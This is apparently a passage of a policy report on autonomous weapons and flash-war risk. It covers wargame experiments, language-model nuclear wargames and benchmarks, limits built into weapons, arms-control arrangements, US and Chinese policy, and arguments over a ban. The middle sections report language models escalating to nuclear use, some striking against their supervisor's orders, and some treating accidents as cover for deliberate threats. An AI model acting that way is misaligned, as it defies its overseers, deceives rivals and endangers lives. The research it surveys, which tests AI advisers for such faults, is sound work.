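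None of the drone teams used force. They proposed diplomatic protests, armed escorts or a higher state of alert. All three teams with a crewed aircraft planned air strikes, and most also wanted to send troops into enemy territory to recover the bodies. Lin-Greenberg considered seven teams too few for statistical analysis. But if three teams would have planned air strikes whatever the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be the three with the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

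Lin-Greenberg's study is good evidence that leaders can treat the loss of a machine as minor, as the United States did in 2019. But it covers only one drone, shot down by an enemy who followed a script and never responded to the teams' decisions. Lin-Greenberg also expects the lower stakes to make states more willing to send drones into disputed areas and to shoot at each other's. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a tactical game in which players often used robotic combat vehicles explicitly as bait.

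CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a 2023 experiment that is sometimes taken as evidence against the flash-war argument. In two exercises, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience led a nuclear-armed state as a rival threatened one of its allies. Some players received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government, while others did not know. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which the designers had scripted to become steadily more aggressive.

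The two groups' first responses to the crisis did not differ significantly. Both combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure and looked for ways to reduce tensions. Players who didn't know what AI the rival had were, if anything, more eager to talk to it. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

That conclusion is too strong. The experiment compared AI that players knew about with AI that they did not, so no group faced a rival without AI. With only about 15 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the share making a particular choice jumped from roughly 25 to 75 per cent. Players also had time to discuss each move, which they would not have in a flash war. CSIS has better grounds for its observation that earlier games, including RAND's, were designed to give perspective rather than to test a hypothesis.

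### Early games with language models

War games with human players are slow and expensive to repeat, whereas a computer can play hundreds overnight. Language models may also end up advising real governments, so their behaviour in these games is of interest in itself. The American military first tried replacing players with computers decades ago. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that play then became more "rational" but also involved more nuclear weapons.

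In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented nations. All five escalated in ways hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, though peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 follow-up with 12 later models. Some of these launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning ability did not remove the problem.

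In the game by Rivera and colleagues, a language model also acted as referee, working out the consequences of each move. That is a weakness, because the referee's choices, as well as the players', can then worsen a crisis. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this effect escalation through adjudication.

Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis. The experts, in 21 teams, were given a scenario near Taiwan in which small Chinese vessels face an American carrier group. The teams first set the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, including whether it could fire by itself. They then learned that the weapon had not performed as intended and had killed Chinese crew members, and had to decide what to do next. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each played 80 simulated games with the same instructions.

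Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the weapon fire by itself. It also became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues told the models to play a team of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths", the results did not change significantly, which is a serious flaw in a tool meant to imitate particular leaders. The human sample was also small, with fewer than three expert teams for each of the experiment's eight versions.

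### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most elaborate language-model war game so far. Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through crises such as a contest over resources or a threat to an ally. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

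On every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its rival's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers to rank them. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, as if an officer had misunderstood an order, and only that model knew about the accident.

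In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one threatened a strategic attack, the kind aimed at an enemy's homeland. The table shows each model's record. The wins exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
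|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

People seem to be more restrained, although no human has played Payne's game. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics from many countries. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack.

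In about 650 decisions, no model in Payne's tournament chose any of the eight accommodating actions among the 30 available, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was returning to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Otherwise, they de-escalated only by using less violence than before. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

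Payne suggests that the models' training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may be a simpler explanation. Every game ended with a winner, and some prompts told a model that it was the aggressor and might not get another chance.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. In open-ended games, it typically escalated little further than nuclear posturing, and it lost to both rivals. When the scenario had a known last turn, it typically went beyond threatening a strategic strike, and it won most of its games. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, just after Gemini had predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. A test without a deadline would have given a very misleading picture of this model.

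The deadline meant that a losing side had no later turn in which to recover and no future relationship to protect. GPT-5.2 did not have to decide any faster on the last turn, so the change in its behavior is not evidence about machine speed. A government that expected to lose its forces within hours might feel similar pressure, but so might one that faced an election. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

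Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. The opposing side could not tell an accidental escalation from a deliberate one, and the side responsible sometimes tried to exploit the confusion. In one game Claude wrote that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. In another, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now think it unpredictable. Real leaders who claim an escalation was accidental also have to overcome the suspicion that it was deliberate.

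Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both involving GPT-5.2, while Gemini chose the third deliberately. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in the other, an expanded nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The program turned both into a full strategic attack.

### Whether the model or the game causes the escalation

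A much larger test published later in 2026 found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

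Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in between 8 and 22 per cent of answers.

This result differs from Payne's partly because Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, still far below the tournament's 64 to 86 per cent. Part of the remaining gap probably arises because a model in the tournament could face a crisis that had been getting worse for ten turns, while each benchmark question stood alone.

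The instructions given to the AI players may account for more of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had AI players lead two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words, and they avoided war. They avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

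If this holds up, much of the escalation in earlier games came from telling a model to win. League and Dawson caution that they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, since it left the aims open and had no menu of moves, so they cannot tell which change mattered. Even if the finding is right, it would not show that AI advisers are safe, because governments in a crisis generally have aims.

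Small changes of wording also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. In the benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. Answers could also change when the same question was repeated exactly. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

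The studies still agree on several points. Models readily threaten nuclear attack but seldom choose all-out nuclear war. They differ widely from one another, and pressure can make them more aggressive. In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear option about 4 percentage points more often when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. In Payne's tournament, deadlines shifted its behavior in the same direction, but by much more.

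These results describe particular models, most of which are now out of date. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4, have superseded the three in Payne's tournament and the American ones in the benchmark. An informal test by Fitoussi (2026), *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, suggests that some models still respond differently depending on the countries involved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to save 1,000 of its own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck 27 times out of 32 when the enemy was Chinese and never when the enemy was American. Fitoussi did not find the same pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation.

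### What a better test would measure

None of these studies measured how weapons interact within a fraction of a second. In the language-model games, a turn has no fixed length, and each side waits for the program to collect the other's move. Language models are unlikely to fly a swarm, because they usually take seconds to answer and a drone a hundred metres away may arrive in two seconds. The games are evidence about the advice leaders might receive from these models after a clash.

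A test of the weapons themselves could begin in simulation. Two teams would write control software for opposing swarms without seeing each other's code, each testing its own until it seemed safe. A referee would then place the swarms close together, with orders to defend themselves but not to start a fight, and add sun glare, lost radio links and the occasional drone that swerves. The referee would record how often anyone fired and how many shots each side fired for every shot it received. Those two ratios, one for each side, are the strengths in the feedback model. If 3,000 standoffs passed without a shot, one could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would lead to shooting. The teams could then repeat some of the trials with real drones and harmless lasers to find problems the simulation missed.

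At the next stage, teams of experienced officials would learn the outcome of a simulated clash and decide how to respond to a live opponent. The organisers would vary at random whether anyone had died, whether a person had approved the first shot, and whether the teams had five minutes or a day. The experiment would need far more players than anyone has used so far. If a short time limit raised the share of teams that retaliate from 20 to 40 per cent, the organisers would need about 80 teams in each group to detect the change reliably. With four people to a team, as in Lin-Greenberg's experiment, that is 640 people for a single comparison.

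Research on AI advisers is easier to improve. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only whether the game sets the goals and whether the players choose actions from a menu. Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the benchmark's questions to provide a human standard for comparison. Until such work is done, Matlin seems right to advise using these games to find faults in AI advisers and keeping the games' results out of war plans.

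The hardest part of the weapons test would be getting realistic software, since armies keep theirs secret. Outside researchers would have to write stand-ins. Two allied armies that had developed their drones separately could run a more realistic test, because they have less to hide from each other and would want to know anyway whether their swarms can safely fly in the same airspace.

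## Limits that keep time for human decisions

A navy that worries about two swarms meeting in a crisis can act before anyone runs better experiments. It can restrict what its drones can do when nobody is in contact with them, and when and where its officers switch them on. Most of these restrictions reduce the navy's effectiveness in combat. In the delegation game, a state can adopt a restriction with a small effect whatever its rival does, but one with a large effect may make sense only if the rival accepts something similar.

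### Limits built into the weapon

A weapon can enforce each of the limits in the table without a supervisor, and one state can adopt any of them alone.

| Limit | Danger it reduces | Cost in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed area | Attacks in places nobody considered | Targets escape by leaving the area |
| Time limit | Attacks after conditions change, such as during a ceasefire | The weapon may expire before a target appears |
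| Permitted target types | Deaths, and attacks on nuclear-related sites | The enemy can use or imitate other types |
| Maximum number of attacks | Total harm, and the length of an exchange | The enemy can outlast the weapon |
| Shutdown when the radio link fails | Attacks that nobody can stop | A jammer can disarm the weapon |
| Defence against missiles and drones only | Exchanges in which each side's weapons attack the other's | Enemy launchers survive |

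Of these limits, time limits have been in use the longest. Under a convention agreed at The Hague in 1907, a free-floating contact mine must become harmless within an hour of leaving its owner's control. A 1996 protocol covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 per cent of them must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. States will evidently accept a timer on a weapon that acts without an operator, although navies in the world wars laid mines far more freely than the 1907 convention intended.

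Limits on flight time are also harder to defeat by deception than limits on area. A drone can stay inside a fixed area only if it knows where it is, and false satellite signals can give it the wrong position. In late 2024, dozens of Russian Shahed drones strayed into Belarus, Russia's ally, probably because Ukraine had faked the signals they used to navigate. But a drone that flies at 50 metres a second and shuts down after ten minutes will end up within about 30 kilometres of its launch point, however wrong its navigation is.

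Limits on target types matter because governments have reacted less strongly to wrecked machines than to dead crews. A drone that may attack only uncrewed vehicles is therefore less likely to start a war than one that may attack anything. But the limit depends on how reliably the drone's software recognises targets.

Automatic shutdown is the hardest limit to persuade an army to accept when it wants autonomy because of jamming. A compromise is to let a drone that loses its link finish attacking the target a person chose, but not look for another.

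Navies have decades of experience with confining autonomy to defence, and guns that fire only at incoming missiles cannot start an escalation loop. This limit does not prevent friendly fire, however. In 1991 the Phalanx gun on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a decoy cloud released by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the *Missouri*, causing little damage. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was also firing in self-defence.

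### How a cap bounds the harm

Suppose a navy sends out 50 drones with six missiles each. If the drones share a fault, they could make 300 wrong attacks. Allowing each drone only one attack before a person renews its permission reduces the maximum to 50. Giving that permission to only ten drones reduces it to 10. If one missile can kill at most 20 people, the worst case falls from 6,000 deaths to 200. The limit does not depend on how quickly a supervisor reacts, so it holds even if nobody can intervene.

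The navy has to assign these permissions before launch. If the drones instead shared an allowance and counted it down by radio, jamming could block the updates on how much was left.

A cap on one side's shots can also limit the other side's fire. In the feedback model's growing exchange, where A fires 1.5 shots for each shot it receives and B fires 0.8, A fires about 1,180 shots in 30 rounds. If A's weapons must stop after 10 shots, they reach the limit in about six rounds. B fires about 8 shots in reply, so the exchange ends after roughly 18 shots in total, even though B has no cap.

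This works only if B's weapons fire in response to A's. An enemy that intended to attack would continue after the drones had used up their permission to fire. The navy could reduce this risk by capping attacks on ships, launchers and people while letting its drones shoot at incoming munitions without limit. Even then, a cap limits how many mistakes the drones can make but not how serious each one is, so a single missile that sinks the wrong ship could still cause a crisis.

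### Rules for crews and commanders

A state can also keep its weapons as they are and restrict their use. For example, it can require a person to approve the first shot of any confrontation. If a swarm then mistook a glint of sunlight for an attack, an officer would review the alarm before the swarm fired and might notice the mistake. The drawback is that the swarm may have to take the first hit.

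The border between India and China offers some evidence that rules on firing can contain a clash. The two countries agreed in 1996 not to open fire within two kilometres of the line that separates their forces. In June 2020 their soldiers fought there with clubs and stones, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. India's foreign minister said that Indian troops carried guns but followed a long-standing practice of not using them in such confrontations. The two nuclear-armed states then spent months in a standoff without going to war. Programmers could give drones the same rule, though the soldiers also had their own reasons for restraint.

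The further apart opposing forces are, the more time a person has to approve the first shot. Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to decide and the defending weapon needs 5 seconds to reach its target. In those 35 seconds, an attack drone at 50 metres a second covers 1.75 kilometres, a jet drone at 600 kilometres an hour covers 5.8 kilometres, and a cruise missile at 280 metres a second covers 9.8 kilometres. Forces that stay further apart than these distances have time to ask a person, provided they detect the attack at once.

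A navy that keeps its ships back cannot stop a rival from closing the gap, and it may have to give up disputed water. Keeping forces apart therefore works best when both sides agree to it. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared ceasefires between states since 1946 and found that peace tended to last longer where the two sides had created a demilitarised zone. She studied wars that had already ended, so her findings are only indirect evidence about a crisis.

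A rule that people must approve every strike on another state's territory sacrifices less military advantage. Targets on land are usually minutes away and often do not move, so a short delay makes little difference. Governments already treat such strikes as political decisions. The United States did not let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia until November 2024, nearly three years into the full-scale war.

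A delay before automatic retaliation slows an exchange even if only one side adopts it, because each round includes a response from both sides. If A's software waits 60 seconds and B's replies in one, a round takes at least 61 seconds, and a supervisor who needs 40 seconds to step in can do so before A's first reply. The delay suits cyber operations and strikes on distant launch sites, but not a gun defending a ship, because the ship would be hit during the wait. Securities regulators and exchanges have tested pauses in markets, but there seems to be no comparable evidence from combat.

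The weakness of all these rules is that the other side cannot see them. A commander can also cancel one with a single order, probably when that rule matters most.

### Arrangements between rivals

Confidence-building measures are arrangements that lower the risk of war by mistake. According to Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, they have included information exchange, limits on military activity and verification. They do little to reduce a military's ability to fight, but most of them work only if another state agrees to take part.

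A hotline can help leaders after a clash between machines, but it cannot prevent the clash, and leaders do not always use it. India and Pakistan had one in 2022, yet India took two days to admit that it had launched a missile by accident. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

States can notify a rival of a launch or exercise before the rival's sensors detect it. The warning has to reach the people who watch those sensors. In January 1995 Norway told Russia it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, and the launch set off an alert. An autonomous system would need the notice in a form its software could use.

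Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement would create a forum where states share information about their deployed military systems that use machine learning. He suggests building on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of dangerous encounters. In May 1967, for example, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships on successive days.

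The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required ships to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. Each side gave several days' notice of activities that could endanger shipping, and naval officers met every year to review complaints. Neither side had to reduce its fleet or reveal how its weapons worked. Serious incidents became less common afterwards, although relations between the two countries were also improving. The agreement could not prevent deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet warships rammed two American ships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

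Some of these rules would work well for drones. A rule that drones stay 100 metres apart, for example, would have prevented the imaginary clash between the dodging drone and the one that followed it, without requiring either state to reveal its software. The rule against aiming weapons is harder to copy, because a sailor can see a gun turn but can't see software change modes.

A forum can also close when states need it. China suspended its maritime safety talks with the American military in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. Rules already programmed into drones would have kept working during the suspension, which is a reason to agree on distances and signals as well as meetings.

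States could also agree never to let autonomous weapons attack nuclear forces or the radars and communications that serve them. This would reduce the risk that a conventional attack looks like preparation for a nuclear one. A state can start on its own by keeping such sites off its weapons' target lists. One drawback is that China's DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, would be safe from autonomous attack even when they carried conventional ones. An enemy might also park conventional launchers beside protected sites to shield them.

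India and Pakistan have a related agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, through several crises. The agreement covers reactors and similar facilities but not missile forces, whose locations a state would be much less willing to list.

### The Political Declaration and the Biden-Xi statement

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life cycle, to train its users to guard against automation bias, and to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These promises address the loss of human intervention and put a military at little disadvantage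 in combat. They are not legally binding, and any state can follow them even if others do not.

Horowitz counts sixty endorsing states and still lists the declaration among existing measures in 2026. China and Russia never joined, so it does little for the most dangerous pairs of rivals. American interest in such texts also seems to have faded. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a separate set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

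The first version of the declaration called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the revised text left this out. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. Both sides conceded little, since leaders rarely want to give up that decision. But the two governments did not define human control or provide any way to check it, so an officer who approves whatever a warning system recommends might satisfy the wording.

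The statement has no legal force, and the American rules behind it have weakened. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that forbade using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, rescinds the Biden memorandum on AI and national security and its "associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the framework. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a classified annex that might.

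Congress declared in its defence act of December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act contains a stronger rule, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rule would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

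### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before a weapon is fielded, its developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start choosing its own targets if it loses its radio link.

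The directive does not ban any category of autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is wrong if it means that a person approves each attack, because a commander who chooses the area, the time and the kind of target can satisfy the directive without seeing any individual target. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review by senior officials in cases of urgent military need, which is when a race would put the most pressure on safety.

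Other countries' rules also use "appropriate" flexibly. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The vagueness is partly deliberate, because a ship's gun and a roaming drone need different kinds of supervision. But because of it, outsiders can rarely show that a state has broken its own rule.

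The 2023 revision added no major new limits on development, according to Breaking Defense. It mostly clarified the process, with a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide programmes through it. Trump's memorandum ordered an overdue update, to be followed by a review every year. It calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but also for faster adoption. CSIS wants the new definition to cover software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them. This would close a gap, because such software could make the decision while each drone only carried it out.

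The Senate committee's draft is more specific than the current directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures and near misses. Such records might help a government show a rival that an attack was an accident. But the committee did not set a minimum time for a person to intervene, so a weapon might meet the requirements even if nobody could stop it in time. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

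Rules also need people to enforce them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The administration also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The Senate draft would make that office responsible for testing autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies.

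### China's position

China says that weapons should remain under human control, and in a 2021 paper on military AI it urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable. An unacceptable weapon has all five of these features: it is lethal, people have no control over it at any point during its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns on its own in ways that exceed human expectations.

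Hardly any weapon an army would want meets this description. The Harpy does not, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. A swarm with a stop button would also be acceptable, even if the fighting ended before anyone could press it. The Chinese definition therefore leaves out most of the weapons that could cause a flash war. Still, China and the Pentagon both accept in principle that people should be able to stop an autonomous weapon, so talks could start with how much time that requires.

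### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can refuse to let armed forces use their products in certain ways, but this slows delegation only if the customer has no good alternative. In 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, after thousands of employees protested. Other companies continued the work. In 2022 the Chinese drone maker DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine, but both armies kept getting its drones through other sellers.

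The largest dispute so far, between the Pentagon and Anthropic, began early in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for every lawful purpose. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* says Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human involvement, and a $200 million contract collapsed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The limits still allowed a large military role, and NOTUS mentions reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran.

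The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors not to do business with it, even on unrelated work. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against these measures and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order blocks them permanently, but *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the Pentagon can still choose another supplier. A separate, narrower case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington when she ruled, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

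Trump's June memorandum makes such limits harder to maintain. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it without the government's approval. This is reasonable, since few armies would go to war with weapons a supplier could switch off. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

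OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. According to the wording OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause may rule out very little, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment".

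## The case for and against a ban in advance

When one state limits its own autonomous weapons, its rivals can still race to develop theirs. Many governments and campaigners therefore want a treaty that binds everyone, and some want it to ban certain weapons. They are asking states to accept these limits before any clash between autonomous weapons has started a war.

### Acting before the danger is proven

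One reason to act anyway is that the harm could be very large. Suppose autonomous weapons add one chance in 1,000 each year of a war that kills a million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, though nearly every year would have none. A ban that removed half the risk would save 500 lives a year on average, and governments could weigh this against the ban's drawbacks.

Waiting for evidence may not help much. Even if rival swarms would start a war once every 50 years on average, there is an 82 per cent chance that they would start none in ten years. After ten such years, an observer could be 95 per cent confident only that the annual risk was below about 26 per cent. Near misses would provide more evidence, but armies have good reasons to keep them secret.

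Delay also makes agreement harder. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people cannot foresee a technology's harms while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time the harms are clear, it has become expensive to change. An army that has dismissed its gunners and planned its defence around software would have to recruit and train people before it could comply with a treaty requiring human approval, and its rival might not be doing the same.

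Critics reply that the danger is speculative, and that precaution could justify banning almost anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle gives no guidance when both action and inaction carry risks. A ban might weaken a state's defences and so invite an attack, another large harm that nobody could prove beforehand. The one chance in 1,000 used above is also a guess, and at one in a million the average falls to one death a year.

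The Patriot shootdowns and the 2010 market crash show that people can lose control of fast automated systems, so the danger is not purely speculative. But evidence is lacking for the last step, in which a clash escalates into a war. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on its drawbacks, which would be much smaller for a narrow ban than for a broad one.

### Which weapons to ban

| Ban on | Effect on the risk of a flash war | Main difficulty |
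|---|---|---|
| All autonomous weapons | Removes the weapons that could react to each other | Also removes ship and missile defences already in service |
| Weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict | Removes the least reliable weapons | Two weapons that are predictable alone may not be predictable together |
| Weapons that people cannot supervise and stop in time | Leaves someone able to end an exchange | States must agree on what "in time" means |
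| Weapons that target people | Makes deaths, and so retaliation, less likely | Leaves swarms that attack ships and aircraft |

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limiting the rest. Campaigners call this a two-tier approach. This approach addresses the humanitarian objections well but the argument from speed less well. Two swarms that attack only warships and behave as designed might comply with both bans and still start shooting at each other.

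For that argument, the important ban is on weapons that nobody can stop in time. A treaty could, for example, require that a supervisor be able to halt any attack on a crewed ship or a land target within ten seconds. This would be a severe limit, because jamming can cut the link that carries the order to stop.

### Defence, civilians and definitions

A ban on all autonomous weapons would leave ships without their last defence against missiles. The usual reply is to exempt weapons that fire only at incoming missiles and drones, since these cannot start an escalation loop. This answers most of the objection, but a defender may also want to destroy the launchers, and an exempt interceptor might need only a new target list to attack them.

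Ukraine's drones need autonomy to survive jamming, but a treaty could allow a drone to finish an attack that a person had ordered, so Ukraine would lose little that it uses today. It might lose a great deal in a few years if drones that choose their own targets become reliable.

Autonomous weapons might also spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine need not shoot out of fear or revenge, and can hold its fire because it doesn't need to protect itself. The United States made a related argument in a 2018 paper for UN talks, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Its examples included munitions that destroy themselves if they miss and software that helps commanders notice civilians. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* expresses concern about these weapons, but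 also accepts that new technologies could help protect civilians "in certain circumstances".

Several of these benefits don't depend on letting the weapon choose its target. A person can still make the decision when a munition is able to destroy itself or software warns of a school nearby, and a remotely controlled robot can also hold its fire. Where a machine does choose better than a soldier, the benefit also depends on how often armies use it. If each attack were half as likely to kill a civilian but an army made three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by 50 per cent. The possible benefit is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons for ever, but a weaker reason to allow ones that nobody can stop.

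Another common objection is that autonomous weapons are hard to define, since the same drone can be autonomous or not depending on its settings. This objection weakened in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text is not a treaty and states could reopen it, but it shows that rivals can agree on a definition. A treaty could also regulate conduct without classifying every machine, for instance by forbidding attacks that nobody can stop.

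A ban with agreed wording can still fail if manufacturers design weapons to fall just outside it, for example by adding a stop button that nobody has time to press.

### Whether it is already too late

Russia has probably used drones that choose their own targets, and the computers inside them cost a few hundred dollars. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or make some autonomous weapons. She meant this as a reason to act quickly on a ban, though a sceptic could conclude that a ban is not worth pursuing.

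But states have banned weapons after using them. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War. A 1925 protocol banned its use, a 1993 convention banned possession, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpiles in 2023. That took almost a century, so late bans are possible but slow. Criminals using cheap drones are also a different problem from a flash war, which requires large forces facing each other. Few states have fielded autonomous weapons in such numbers, so a ban on large swarms would still come in advance, though perhaps not by many years.

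### Why cheating is hard to detect

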